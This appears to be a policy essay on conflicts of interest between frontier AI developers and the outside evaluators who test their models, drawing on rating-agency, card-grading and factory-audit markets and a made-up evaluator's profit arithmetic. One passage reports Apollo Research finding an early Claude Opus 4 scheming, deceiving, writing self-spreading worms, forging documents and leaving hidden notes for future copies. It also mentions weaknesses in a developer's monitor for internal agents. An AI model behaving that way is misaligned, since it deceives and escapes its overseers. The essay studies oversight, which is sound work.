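A.M. Best had been the only agency rating American property and liability insurers for decades when S&P entered the market at the end of the 1980s. S&P had issued full ratings for only 25 of these insurers by 1992, and for more than 250 by the end of the decade. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) explains why a newcomer could succeed by being strict.

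Suppose, with invented figures, that the existing agency gives an A to every insurer with less than a 1% chance of failing within a year. One insurer with a 0.2% chance and another with a 0.9% chance both get an A. Customers can't tell them apart, so the safer insurer can charge only as much as the average A insurer. A newcomer now offers an A that requires a chance below 0.5%. The safer insurer will buy this second rating because it can charge more once customers know it is safer, but the weaker one won't. The strict newcomer thus gets its business from the better insurers within each of the old agency's grades.

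Doherty and colleagues compared the standards of two insurance raters, S&P and A.M. Best. They used public data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year, and found that S&P required insurers to be safer than A.M. Best did for a similar grade. S&P's standards were still higher after the researchers accounted for insurers choosing whether to seek a second rating. The insurers that went to S&P were better than average within their A.M. Best grade. A.M. Best also responded to S&P's arrival by revealing more in its own ratings.

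These results depend on a good estimate of how safe each insurer was. Becker and Milbourn say that the study relies on one model of what the ratings should have been. If the model misses something that S&P took into account, S&P might look stricter than it was. The second test reduces this worry but uses similar information.

This good news may matter less than the fact that insurers could buy S&P's rating without giving up A.M. Best's. In 2000 A.M. Best still rated 94.7% of insurance companies and S&P 27.5%. The weaker insurers in each grade kept A.M. Best's rating and avoided S&P's, which was stricter. A strict AI evaluator could likewise prosper by serving developers that have good safeguards and want to prove it, while careless developers, whose models most need strict evaluation, met the legal requirement by going to another evaluator.

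Customers made strictness profitable in this market. Insurance brokers often refuse to recommend an insurer rated below A−, and companies that buy insurance pay less for policies from insurers with weaker ratings. Households care less about ratings because state funds protect their policies if the insurer fails. S&P was also a famous company risking a reputation it had earned elsewhere, whereas a start-up might have found it harder to sell an unwelcome opinion.

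A.M. Best does not seem to have become lax since. Basten and Kartasheva (2025), in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, found that it judged insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more strictly than American regulators did. This is weak evidence about the effect of competition, but it is evidence that an agency can compete with rivals for decades and remain stricter than regulators.

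Sports-card grading is a smaller business with a similar history. Collectors pay companies to grade a card's condition and seal it in plastic, because a flawless card can be worth many times as much as a worn one. In *That's News to Me!*, Jin, Kato and List (2010) used field experiments to study these companies. Inexperienced traders learned something new from the first company's grades, but experienced dealers learned little. Later companies set themselves apart with finer grades and more precise signals, and market prices reflected the differences.

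A finer scale isn't necessarily a harsher one, so the newcomers in this study competed on information rather than strictness. But the card's owner gains from the grade only if buyers believe it, and buyers can also look at the card themselves. A card graded by a company known for handing out top grades will sell for less, so buyers indirectly control which company the owner picks.

Competition also appears to help among share analysts. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing this and point to two differences from credit ratings. Large investors indirectly pay for the analysts' work, while the companies being judged do not. Analysts also make short-term forecasts that soon turn out right or wrong, whereas many corporate bonds run for 10 or 20 years.

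### Where frontier AI fits

The table compares conditions in these markets with those in frontier AI. It is an interpretation of five cases, not a statistical result. The cases differ in many ways at once, so any single condition might matter less than it seems.

| Condition | Rivals went with milder findings (vehicle tests, bond ratings, food audits) | Newcomers were stricter or more precise (insurer ratings, sports cards) | Frontier AI |
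|---|---|---|---|
| Who relies on the result | The public and the state; investors and financial regulators; retailers and shoppers | Insurance buyers and brokers; card buyers | Regulators, business customers and the public. Closer to the first group |
| What a stricter finding can earn the client | Nothing for a driver; little for most issuers and factories | Higher prices for a good insurer or a good card | Perhaps sales to cautious business customers; nothing extra where the law requires only a report from an accredited evaluator |
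| Whether errors surface | Rarely for a single car; after years for a bond; seldom traceable to the audit for food | Insolvencies are public, and outsiders can estimate the risk from accounts; card buyers can inspect the card | Rarely and late, unless a second evaluator gets the same access. Closer to the first group |
| Whether prices are fixed | Yes for vehicle tests; no for bonds and food | No | No, but some evaluators charge nothing |
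| How many clients there are | Millions of drivers; thousands of bond issuers; many factories | Hundreds of insurers; many collectors | About six in the United States. Outside both groups |

In the markets in the first three rows, certifiers benefited from being strict. The people relying on their findings could reward clients for choosing a strict certifier, and had some way of checking the findings. Frontier AI could become more like these markets if large customers compared evaluators and refused to rely on weak ones when buying. At present, few of them are likely to know enough to do so.

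Fixed prices do not distinguish the markets where certifiers became more lenient from those where they did not. Bennett and colleagues suspect that holding down the price of a test makes garages compete through leniency, because the law leaves them few other ways to compete. But bond raters and food certifiers can set their own fees, and their findings also became milder. An AI evaluator that takes no payment is in a similar position to a New York garage, because it can't attract developers by charging less.

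Evidence from other markets is least helpful for judging the effect of having few clients. A New York garage that fails a car risks one customer among hundreds, and even a large bond issuer provides a small part of a rating agency's income. An evaluator that displeases one of six developers risks about a sixth of its potential market, and could lose more if its report puts off the other five.

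## Few buyers who keep coming back and control access

Birch, the made-up evaluator, gained by softening a report whenever the chance of exposure was below 7.5%. It had five clients, each worth $4 million in future business. If the same $20 million came from 1,000 clients, each would be worth $20,000. Raising the chance of keeping one of them from 60% to 90% would then bring in an average of $6,000, while exposure would still cost Birch nearly all of its $20 million. Softening would pay only if the chance of exposure were below about 0.03%.

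The size of the business does not affect this calculation. If all clients are worth the same and a scandal drives away every client except the one that benefited, the break-even chance of exposure is d (the improvement in the odds of keeping the client) divided by the number of other clients. If d is 0.3, that chance is 0.6% for an evaluator with fifty clients, 6% for one that serves all six likely American developers, and 30% for one with only two clients.

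Real clients differ in size. If the evaluator Birch got half its income from the developer Alder and an eighth from each of four others, a lenient report on Alder would be profitable at any chance of exposure below 30%, but a lenient report on one of the others would be profitable only below about 4%. An evaluator in that position might be strict with small developers and lenient with the largest, whose models probably matter most.

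Other developers also read the report on Alder. Suppose a harsh report lowers Birch's chance of keeping each of its other four equal clients by five percentage points. The report then costs Birch a further $0.8 million, and the break-even chance rises from 7.5% to 12.5%. A garage that fails one driver's car does not lose other customers this way, because the next driver never hears about it.

Having many clients does not guarantee strictness, though. New York's garages had hundreds of customers each, but they still passed more cars when they had rivals nearby. Presumably the state had almost no chance of catching any single false pass.

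### What large clients got from rating agencies

Some evidence that rating agencies favored large clients comes from the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks bundled home loans and sold the bundles in slices as mortgage-backed securities, and agencies rated each slice. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) compared similar slices from large and small issuers. During the boom of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher interest on the large issuers' slices, and the prices of those slices later fell further. Investors apparently suspected that agencies had been more lenient with their most important clients, and they seem to have been right. The evidence is indirect, since large issuers may also have bought worse loans in ways that the agencies honestly missed.

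Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, looked at how much business each issuer gave each agency, a closer measure of a certifier's temptation to be lenient than the issuer's size. Agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. This favouritism was stronger for very complex products and for products sold during the boom.

Like AI developers, these issuers kept returning with products that outsiders could hardly value. The studies may understate an AI evaluator's temptation to be lenient, because an evaluator depends more on each client than the rating agencies did. They may also overstate it, because a harsh rating often cost an agency its current fee as well as future business.

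Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, explains why having few buyers may itself make ratings more lenient. A rater wants investors to think it credible and issuers to think it lenient. A private reputation for leniency is worth little when there are many issuers, but when there are few and they come back, the rater can inflate ratings to build that reputation while the public still trusts it. The handful of frontier developers could likewise learn which evaluators are lenient much sooner than the public could.

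### Access as a reward

A developer can withhold access as well as fees. METR is funded by donations (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026), but it still needs developers to cooperate. Its website lists five that have worked with it on risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If they stopped cooperating, METR could still test models after their release, but it would learn much less, because safeguards on a public model can hide what it is able to do and usage limits can keep testers from running enough trials. The second premise of the leniency argument, that evaluators gain from being chosen, therefore holds for METR even though no developer pays it.

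Developers can also vary how much access they give. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time. At the lowest level of model access, called black-box, an evaluator can only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. White-box access lets the evaluator examine everything inside the model and train it further to see what emerges. The time allowed ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days.

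Alder can therefore punish Birch without dismissing it. After a harsh report, it might give Birch four days with its next model instead of four weeks, hide the model's chain of thought, and offer the longer assignment to Birch's rival Cedar. Birch could not prove that this was punishment, because Alder could cite respectable reasons for limiting access. Charnock and colleagues mention reasons such as the risk of leaks, the staff time needed to host evaluators, and the danger of delaying a release.

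Less access would also make Birch's next report milder, even if Birch remained just as strict. Evaluators with little time cannot design tests for the particular model or repeat the ones that went wrong, so they miss more of its dangerous capabilities. A developer can therefore get some of the benefits of a lenient evaluator by limiting a strict evaluator's access.

Evaluators have commonly had only brief access to models, even when they had no dispute with the developer. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for some time, and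 some of the worst risks could already have arisen. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't specify what this means in practice.

The best evidence that access influences evaluators comes from METR itself. In its report on the four-company exercise of early 2026, METR wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller judgements. It let each company withdraw silently at any point before clearing its confidential information for publication. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

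METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim that one cannot properly defend is often good practice. But an evaluator with nothing to lose might have tried to establish the claim instead. The reluctance to compare companies is also a problem, since customers can't reward the most careful developer if they don't know which one it is. METR made these concessions without a rival competing for its place, so they are closer to catering than to leniency competition. METR would have found them harder to refuse if a rival had been willing to concede more.

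Professional rules may not solve this problem. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing current findings. He imagines an evaluator who fears he won't be invited back unless his report is glowing, and who has a generous job offer from the company he is judging. The story is a caricature and doesn't show how often this happens, but the incentives are real. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's own disclosures about its autumn assessment of Anthropic. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of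 its team had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined an offer, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

Deeper access may let evaluators learn more but also make them more dependent on the company they evaluate. Since October 2026, Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These evaluators can see far more than a team with a week of black-box access. They also have more to lose, since they could not easily get the same access anywhere else. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, but a team that works on the company's computers seems unlikely to avoid some operational dependence.

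### What developers may remove

If a developer removes the evidence from an evaluator's report, even a harsh conclusion may not persuade readers. The terms on what developers can remove have varied a great deal.

| Assessment | What the developer could do | What happened, according to METR or its staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | Review the report before publication | OpenAI removed some details, with no effect on conclusions or tone |
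| Four-company exercise, published 2026 | Redact its own non-public information, or leave silently before clearing any | Companies removed some supporting detail, and METR did not note every case |
| Review of Anthropic's arguments about misalignment, October 2026 | Veto publication, or redact any part | Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

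Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed the GPT-5 redactions in an online discussion. They covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He thought such a review was reasonable for a publication that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

The developer had the most formal power in the third review but did not use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review was relatively lightweight and that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They probably had less to reveal than the team that spent eleven weeks inside the company. Fewer redactions may therefore mean only that an evaluator saw less confidential information.

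Under the terms of the November assessment, METR could tell readers when Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended significantly on them. This protects against a developer quietly removing the evidence for a harsh finding and leaving the evaluator looking careless. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but a developer that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason, and readers could not tell the difference.

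The developer can also change what an evaluator examines. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. This narrowed the assessment on a question of obvious public interest. There may have been an innocent reason, and METR disclosed the change to its readers. A less open evaluator could have published the same report without mentioning the dropped check.

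### Why a developer might still choose a strict evaluator

The third premise, that developers prefer milder findings, is weaker when a mistake could hurt the developer itself. A company that underestimates what its AI agents can do may lose control of its own systems before any outsider suffers. If it wrongly believes its safeguards work, criminals may find the gap after release, and victims may sue. Charnock and colleagues point out that better access reduces false alarms as well as missed dangers. A developer with a safe model therefore has reason to give a competent evaluator plenty of time.

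Liability can also work in the other direction, because a written warning may help a victim show that the developer knew of the danger. A developer might therefore prefer to receive such warnings privately or not at all.

Investors give developers another reason to want accurate evaluations. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic invited METR in while it was preparing to go public. A company going public has to be careful about what it tells investors, and a credible outside assessment can support its statements. But investors do not necessarily care about the same things as the public. A finding that AI is rapidly speeding up a company's research may worry people who fear losing control of AI and please people about to buy the company's shares.

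Publicity probably disciplines evaluators more in this market than in most. Few people would read the emissions report on a particular Jeep, but a report on a frontier developer attracts journalists and expert critics within days. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long analysis of METR's November assessment, appeared four days after the assessment was published. Mowshowitz observed that the report had led many people to expect faster progress, regretted the extent of the redactions, and supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Such readers make it more likely that somebody will notice a conclusion that does not fit the published evidence, though they are much less able to notice when evidence has been left out.

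Publicity also makes it harder for developers to quietly change evaluators or reduce their access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choices but complained that the assessors got less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI could have hired obscure evaluators but evidently valued respected ones. That preference gives evaluators less reason to be lenient, as long as the public cares which evaluator a developer uses.

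A second evaluator can further increase the chance of exposure. Suppose Birch's soft report on Alder has a 5% chance of being exposed, which is below the 7.5% threshold. If another evaluator tests the same model with the same access and has a 20% chance of publishing something that exposes Birch, the combined chance is 24%, and softening the report is no longer profitable.

That calculation is probably too hopeful for current practice. Evaluators who work on the same model often study different risks, so they rarely check one another's answers. If they disagree, each can say that it made an honest judgement. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on developers to bring in several evaluators and let them publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. The EconoTimes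 article reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A second evaluator is a much better check if it can repeat the first one's test.

### Unwelcome findings in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators have published several findings that embarrass developers, including some from 2025, when evaluators had less access and weaker rights to publish than they do now. There should be few such findings if evaluators routinely gave developers what they wanted.

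In April 2025 METR reported on OpenAI's o3 model and said it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple agent set-ups. It expected that more effort would bring out better performance, so its results might understate what the model could do. This caveat is useful when a developer may quote the results as reassurance.

The following month, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time. Apollo Research had tested an early version and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for internal use. In tests, the model had tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Anthropic attributed much of the trouble to a tendency to obey harmful instructions, trained the model further and released a later version. Anthropic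 published about the worst news an evaluator could give it, but the warning concerned a version it did not release and appeared alongside an account of how it had fixed the problem. A warning about the version on sale would have been a harder test of Anthropic's willingness to publish bad news.

METR's criticisms in 2026 went further because they concerned what developers were doing at the time or had just told the public. In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR objected to the staff survey and to an argument that overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of it. Later that year, according to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

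On 5 November METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic and a review of the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research, and said the company's report understated the acceleration.

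*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. The public version of the August report put the speed-up below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

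This is the closest thing in frontier AI to direct evidence for the third premise. Anthropic described an awkward finding more candidly in private than in public, as a company would if it wanted the truth for itself and a milder account for everyone else. But the difference was small, and both descriptions were defensible. Anthropic also gave METR the private version and allowed it to publish the criticism, which a company determined to mislead would not have done.

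The main finding in November was not entirely unwelcome to Anthropic either. Brinsa notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already named AI's growing role in building AI as his main worry when he called for a slowdown in September. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. METR's criticism of the August report was a better test of its independence than the headline estimate, because METR said that the company had described its own evidence badly.

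These cases show that evaluators can publish unwelcome findings without losing the client. METR criticised Anthropic in May, and the company gave it much deeper access in August. In the inequality for whether leniency benefits an evaluator, d was small for METR and Anthropic during those months, so METR had little to gain by being lenient.

The cases cannot show how often evaluators soften their findings. Suppose evaluators write ten reports and soften two. Readers may see three harsh reports and seven mild ones, but they cannot tell which two of the seven should have been harsher. A few harsh reports therefore show little more than that evaluators are not always lenient. METR described the claims it left out, which evaluators seldom do, and nobody could have inferred those omissions from the published conclusions.

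The published cases also come mainly from developers that had agreed to outside scrutiny before any law required it. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety and would have damaged that reputation by dropping METR after the May review. A developer that cared less about being known for safety might have behaved differently or declined to take part. In the four-company exercise, any company could have left early without the public knowing.

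METR was not competing for fees either, and neither METR nor Apollo was trying to win a legally required assessment from an accredited rival. If such a market had existed in May 2026, Anthropic could have replaced METR with a more lenient accredited evaluator for its next report and still met its legal obligations. The evidence so far is about how two evaluators with strong reputations treated developers that wanted those reputations attached to their work.

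## Developers who also fund the evaluators

Charities and developers together pay for most outside evaluation of frontier AI, according to an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.). A developer's money puts pressure on an evaluator only if the developer can withdraw it, or decline to renew it, after an unwelcome finding. A large gift that has already been paid may therefore exert less pressure than a small contract that comes up for renewal each year.

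### Which money a developer can take back

The most obvious way for a developer to fund an evaluator is to pay it a fee. The developer can usually withhold only the next fee, but if the contract promised a bonus for a clean report, it could withhold part of the current payment too. Fees will probably become more common. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from January 2028. Companies normally pay for the audits they commission.

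Developers also let evaluators use their models for free, and they can stop doing so at any time. METR describes the free tokens it gets from AI companies as significant (tokens are the units in which developers measure use of a model). When METR uses a company's tokens to test that company's unreleased model, they are a form of access that money from elsewhere could not replace. The free tokens METR uses for general research and engineering are closer to income, because METR would otherwise have to pay for them, and a donor could cover that cost.

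A developer can also give an evaluator a grant, for example to build a new test. The developer may be able to cancel later instalments, and it can always decline to renew. Grants attract less suspicion than fees because the developer isn't paying for a verdict on its own model.

If several developers pay into one fund, no single developer can easily cut off an evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, backs the *AI Safety Fund*, which supports independent research and standardised outside evaluations. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund for assessments. A shared fund gives less protection to an evaluator that embarrasses all the developers, for example by finding that no company can reliably contain its own agents.

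People who own shares in a developer may donate to evaluators. The developer can't withdraw these donations, but the donors can, and a harsh report might reduce the value of their shares. Many of these donors presumably give because they worry about AI, and would welcome a harsh report. They still have a financial reason to prefer lenient reports, and this incentive could affect more money if developers go public and their employees can sell their shares.

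METR has tightened its rules on donations from employees of AI companies. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This wording doesn't cover former employees who have kept large shareholdings, or early investors.

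Foundations can have similar conflicts. Coefficient Giving, which funds both AVERI and the research group Epoch AI, forbids its staff to trade in companies on a restricted list. The rule applies only to staff, so a donor whose money they distribute could still own shares in those companies.

Finally, evaluators' own staff may hold shares in a developer or hope to work for one. A bad finding may make the shares worth less. The developer can't take them back, but it can easily withhold a job offer, and nobody outside would know that it had considered making one. Evaluators can make such jobs less tempting by paying well. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies, but those companies can also offer shares. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between the industry and audit jobs.

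### What happens if Birch receives a grant

Birch, the made-up evaluator, has five clients worth $4 million each, and a soft report raises its chance of keeping Alder by 30 percentage points. If it has no other income, Birch gains by softening the report whenever the chance of exposure is below 7.5%.

Suppose that foundations with no ties to any developer promise Birch another $20 million, but would cancel it if they learned that Birch had softened a report. Like the income from routine security audits, this money gives Birch a reason to stay honest, and it lowers the threshold to about 3.3%.

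If Alder provides the $20 million, the grant has the opposite effect. Alder is now worth $24 million to Birch, so a soft report brings an expected gain of $7.2 million (0.3 × $24 million). Birch can expect to profit from softening its report if the chance of exposure is below 45%. If Alder would also abandon Birch after a scandal, the threshold falls to about 19%, which is still far higher than before the grant.

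Equal contributions from every developer make an evaluator richer without making it safer for the evaluator to be strict. If all five developers contribute $4 million each, each client is worth twice as much to Birch, but exposure also costs twice as much, so the threshold is still 7.5% ($2.4 million ÷ $32 million).

The fall to 3.3% depends on the foundations not caring whether Alder is pleased. They may care indirectly, because they value Birch partly for its ability to examine unreleased models. Suppose they would cut their grants by $5 million if Birch lost Alder. Keeping Alder is then worth $9 million, the gain from a soft report rises to $2.7 million, and the threshold returns to about 7.5%. The threshold also returns to about 7.5% if the $20 million comes from an Alder shareholder who is 7.5 percentage points more likely to stop giving after a harsh report.

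METR has a lot of donor funding to lose. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. Many of the donors presumably want accurate evidence and would leave if METR faked it. But money they could no longer withdraw would not deter METR from faking evidence, and some donors might lose interest if developers stopped giving it access.

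### What five evaluators accept

METR and AVERI refuse cash from developers, while Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Epoch AI accept it on various conditions.

AVERI, the non-profit institute that Miles Brundage co-founded to promote audits of frontier AI, had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million when it launched, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out Apollo Research's rules, and *We are committed to transparency* sets out those of FAR.AI, a non-profit that sells some of its testing. Epoch AI, best known for its data and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), lists its donors and contracts in *Our Funding*.

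| Evaluator | Fees from developers | Other money or help linked to developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Free tokens; no donations from frontier-company employees |
| AVERI | None | Free credits from six companies; no cash from frontier companies or their executives |
| Apollo Research | Fair market value, never dependent on the outcome | No separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates |
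| FAR.AI | Market rates where practical | All revenue from for-profit AI developers limited to 10% of the total |
| Epoch AI | Paid projects for several developers | Invests part of its own funds in AI and semiconductor shares |

AVERI's ban applies to executives but not to other staff. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage named several non-executive employees and former employees of frontier companies among AVERI's donors, and said no donor supplied a majority of the money.

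In August 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model without charge. The test used a system that hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's inner workings from AVERI. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the partners published the method but no score. The purpose was to show that the method worked, so there is no reason to suspect that they were hiding a bad result. But the public learned nothing about the model's safety, so refusing fees is not enough to make an evaluation useful to outsiders.

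FAR.AI's 10% limit is the easiest to compare with Birch's position. Suppose one developer supplies the entire 10%, and a soft report again raises the chance of keeping that money by 30 percentage points. If exposure would cost FAR.AI the other 90% of its income, softening the report pays only if the chance of exposure is below about 3.3% (0.3 × 10 ÷ 90). The threshold is lower if several developers share the 10%.

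Readers may have to trust that this limit works without seeing the reports it is meant to protect. FAR.AI says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish, but it also signs non-disclosure agreements and often cannot comment on its tests of unreleased models. An evaluator could also find the limit hard to keep to if the law created a large market for paid audits, unless its donations or other income grew just as fast.

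By contrast, Apollo expected to struggle to meet demand for its work as a non-profit, so in January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It announced a separate team to build tools for monitoring AI agents and an investment round led by the venture capital firm 50Y (Apollo Research, 2026). To protect its mission, Apollo will reserve two board seats, once the board is large enough, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations.

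Apollo's investors don't depend on any developer's approval of a report, as far as the announcement shows, but they have a reason to want Apollo to grow. If developers are its main customers, growth could depend on keeping them happy. Apollo's rules against outcome-based pay and developer grants don't remove its incentive to win another contract.

### Factories that pay for their own inspections

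Evidence from factory inspections suggests that it matters who pays the auditor. Brands often rely on private auditors to check whether their suppliers treat workers legally and safely, and either the brand or the factory may pay for the audit.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 factory audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when an individual auditor had inspected the factory before, and when the audit team had less experience or training.

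The researchers did not assign payment at random, so part of the difference may come from differences between the factories. Well-run factories may be more willing to pay for their own audits. Repeat visits may also turn up fewer violations because the factory has fixed the ones found earlier. Even so, we would expect this pattern if auditors were reluctant to upset whoever paid them.

The finding about repeat visits is a problem for frontier AI, because evaluators learn most by working with the same developer for months. An evaluator that returns every year knows where to look, and its staff get to know the people they would be criticising. Rotating individual staff could help, but few people have the skills to replace them.

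Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of the brand, an outside buyer that pays for the audit because it wants to know about problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or large business customers could fill that role. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it should prefer an accurate report to a favorable one. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can otherwise decline into rubber-stamping, perhaps through auditors' unconscious bias. But they find little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and don't recommend any of them yet.

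The proposal also involves a small conflict of interest. AIUC, the company that helps to certify AI agents, is one of AVERI's donors, and two AIUC staff contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. AIUC insures AI, so it would benefit if insurers became central to auditing. That gives it a reason to want more audits, but not more lenient ones.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI's experience with FrontierMath shows that a developer's money can damage trust in a test even if nobody softens a result. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, original mathematics problems that Epoch published in November 2024 with the help of dozens of mathematicians. OpenAI had paid for its development, but Epoch didn't say so at first.

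Epoch acknowledged the funding on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The following month, it became widely known that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who had written them said they had not known OpenAI was involved. Epoch replied that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership sooner, and admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that a separate set that OpenAI had not seen would allow independent checks.

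There was no evidence that OpenAI had cheated. But its score looked less impressive once people knew that the company had been able to study the questions, and they had no good way to check a verbal promise.

The episode is weaker evidence of leniency than it might seem. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. The model, test settings and problem set differed from those in OpenAI's announcement, so the gap didn't prove that the earlier score was false. Epoch published the result even though it embarrassed OpenAI.

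Epoch has since committed to disclosing any research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. Its funding page lists OpenAI as a partner in developing FrontierMath and in two projects from 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. The page also lists work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Before accepting a project, Epoch asks whether it will keep full editorial control over what it publishes. The conflict of interest remains because Epoch still takes developers' money, but disclosure lets readers allow for it.

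### What the evaluators' own standards leave open

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its first standard, soon after evaluators including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and AVERI founded the group in December 2025. AVERI staff helped to write it, and Brundage called it a good start but only a "bronze standard". METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. Members differ in the funding they accept. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Funding Partnerships*, for instance, rules out all commercial and contract funding.

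The forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 sets out conditions for evaluators who work inside developers. No frontier developer should own or govern them. They should have no other significant business with frontier developers and accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings. The signatories also want evaluators to be protected from retaliation and to have funding they can count on even after unflattering results.

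These conditions rule out a bonus for a clean report and a large consulting contract alongside the assessment. They still allow ordinary fees, even if one developer's assessments supply 90% of an evaluator's income, because the restriction covers only business other than assessments. Secure funding would solve that problem, but the letter doesn't specify who should provide it or how.

It is also unclear whether free credits count as commercial business. A developer can end them without giving a reason, so an evaluator could seldom prove that the credits depended on its findings. Donations from shareholders and the hope of a job fall under a general request to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Disclosure works better for shares than for jobs, because people can list the shares they own but may not admit, even to themselves, that they want a job offer.

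Apollo may soon raise the question of what counts as "significant." It already assesses OpenAI, and it is offering its monitoring tools first to companies at the forefront of developing or using AI agents. If OpenAI bought those tools, Apollo would be selling to a company it assesses. Apollo's 2025 rules, written before it announced the product team, bar grants and investments from such companies but don't mention product sales.

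The signatories want someone to standardise and enforce conditions like these, and they acknowledge that their list is incomplete. For now, an evaluator that ignored the conditions would risk little more than criticism from its peers.

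## Test methods that are not yet settled

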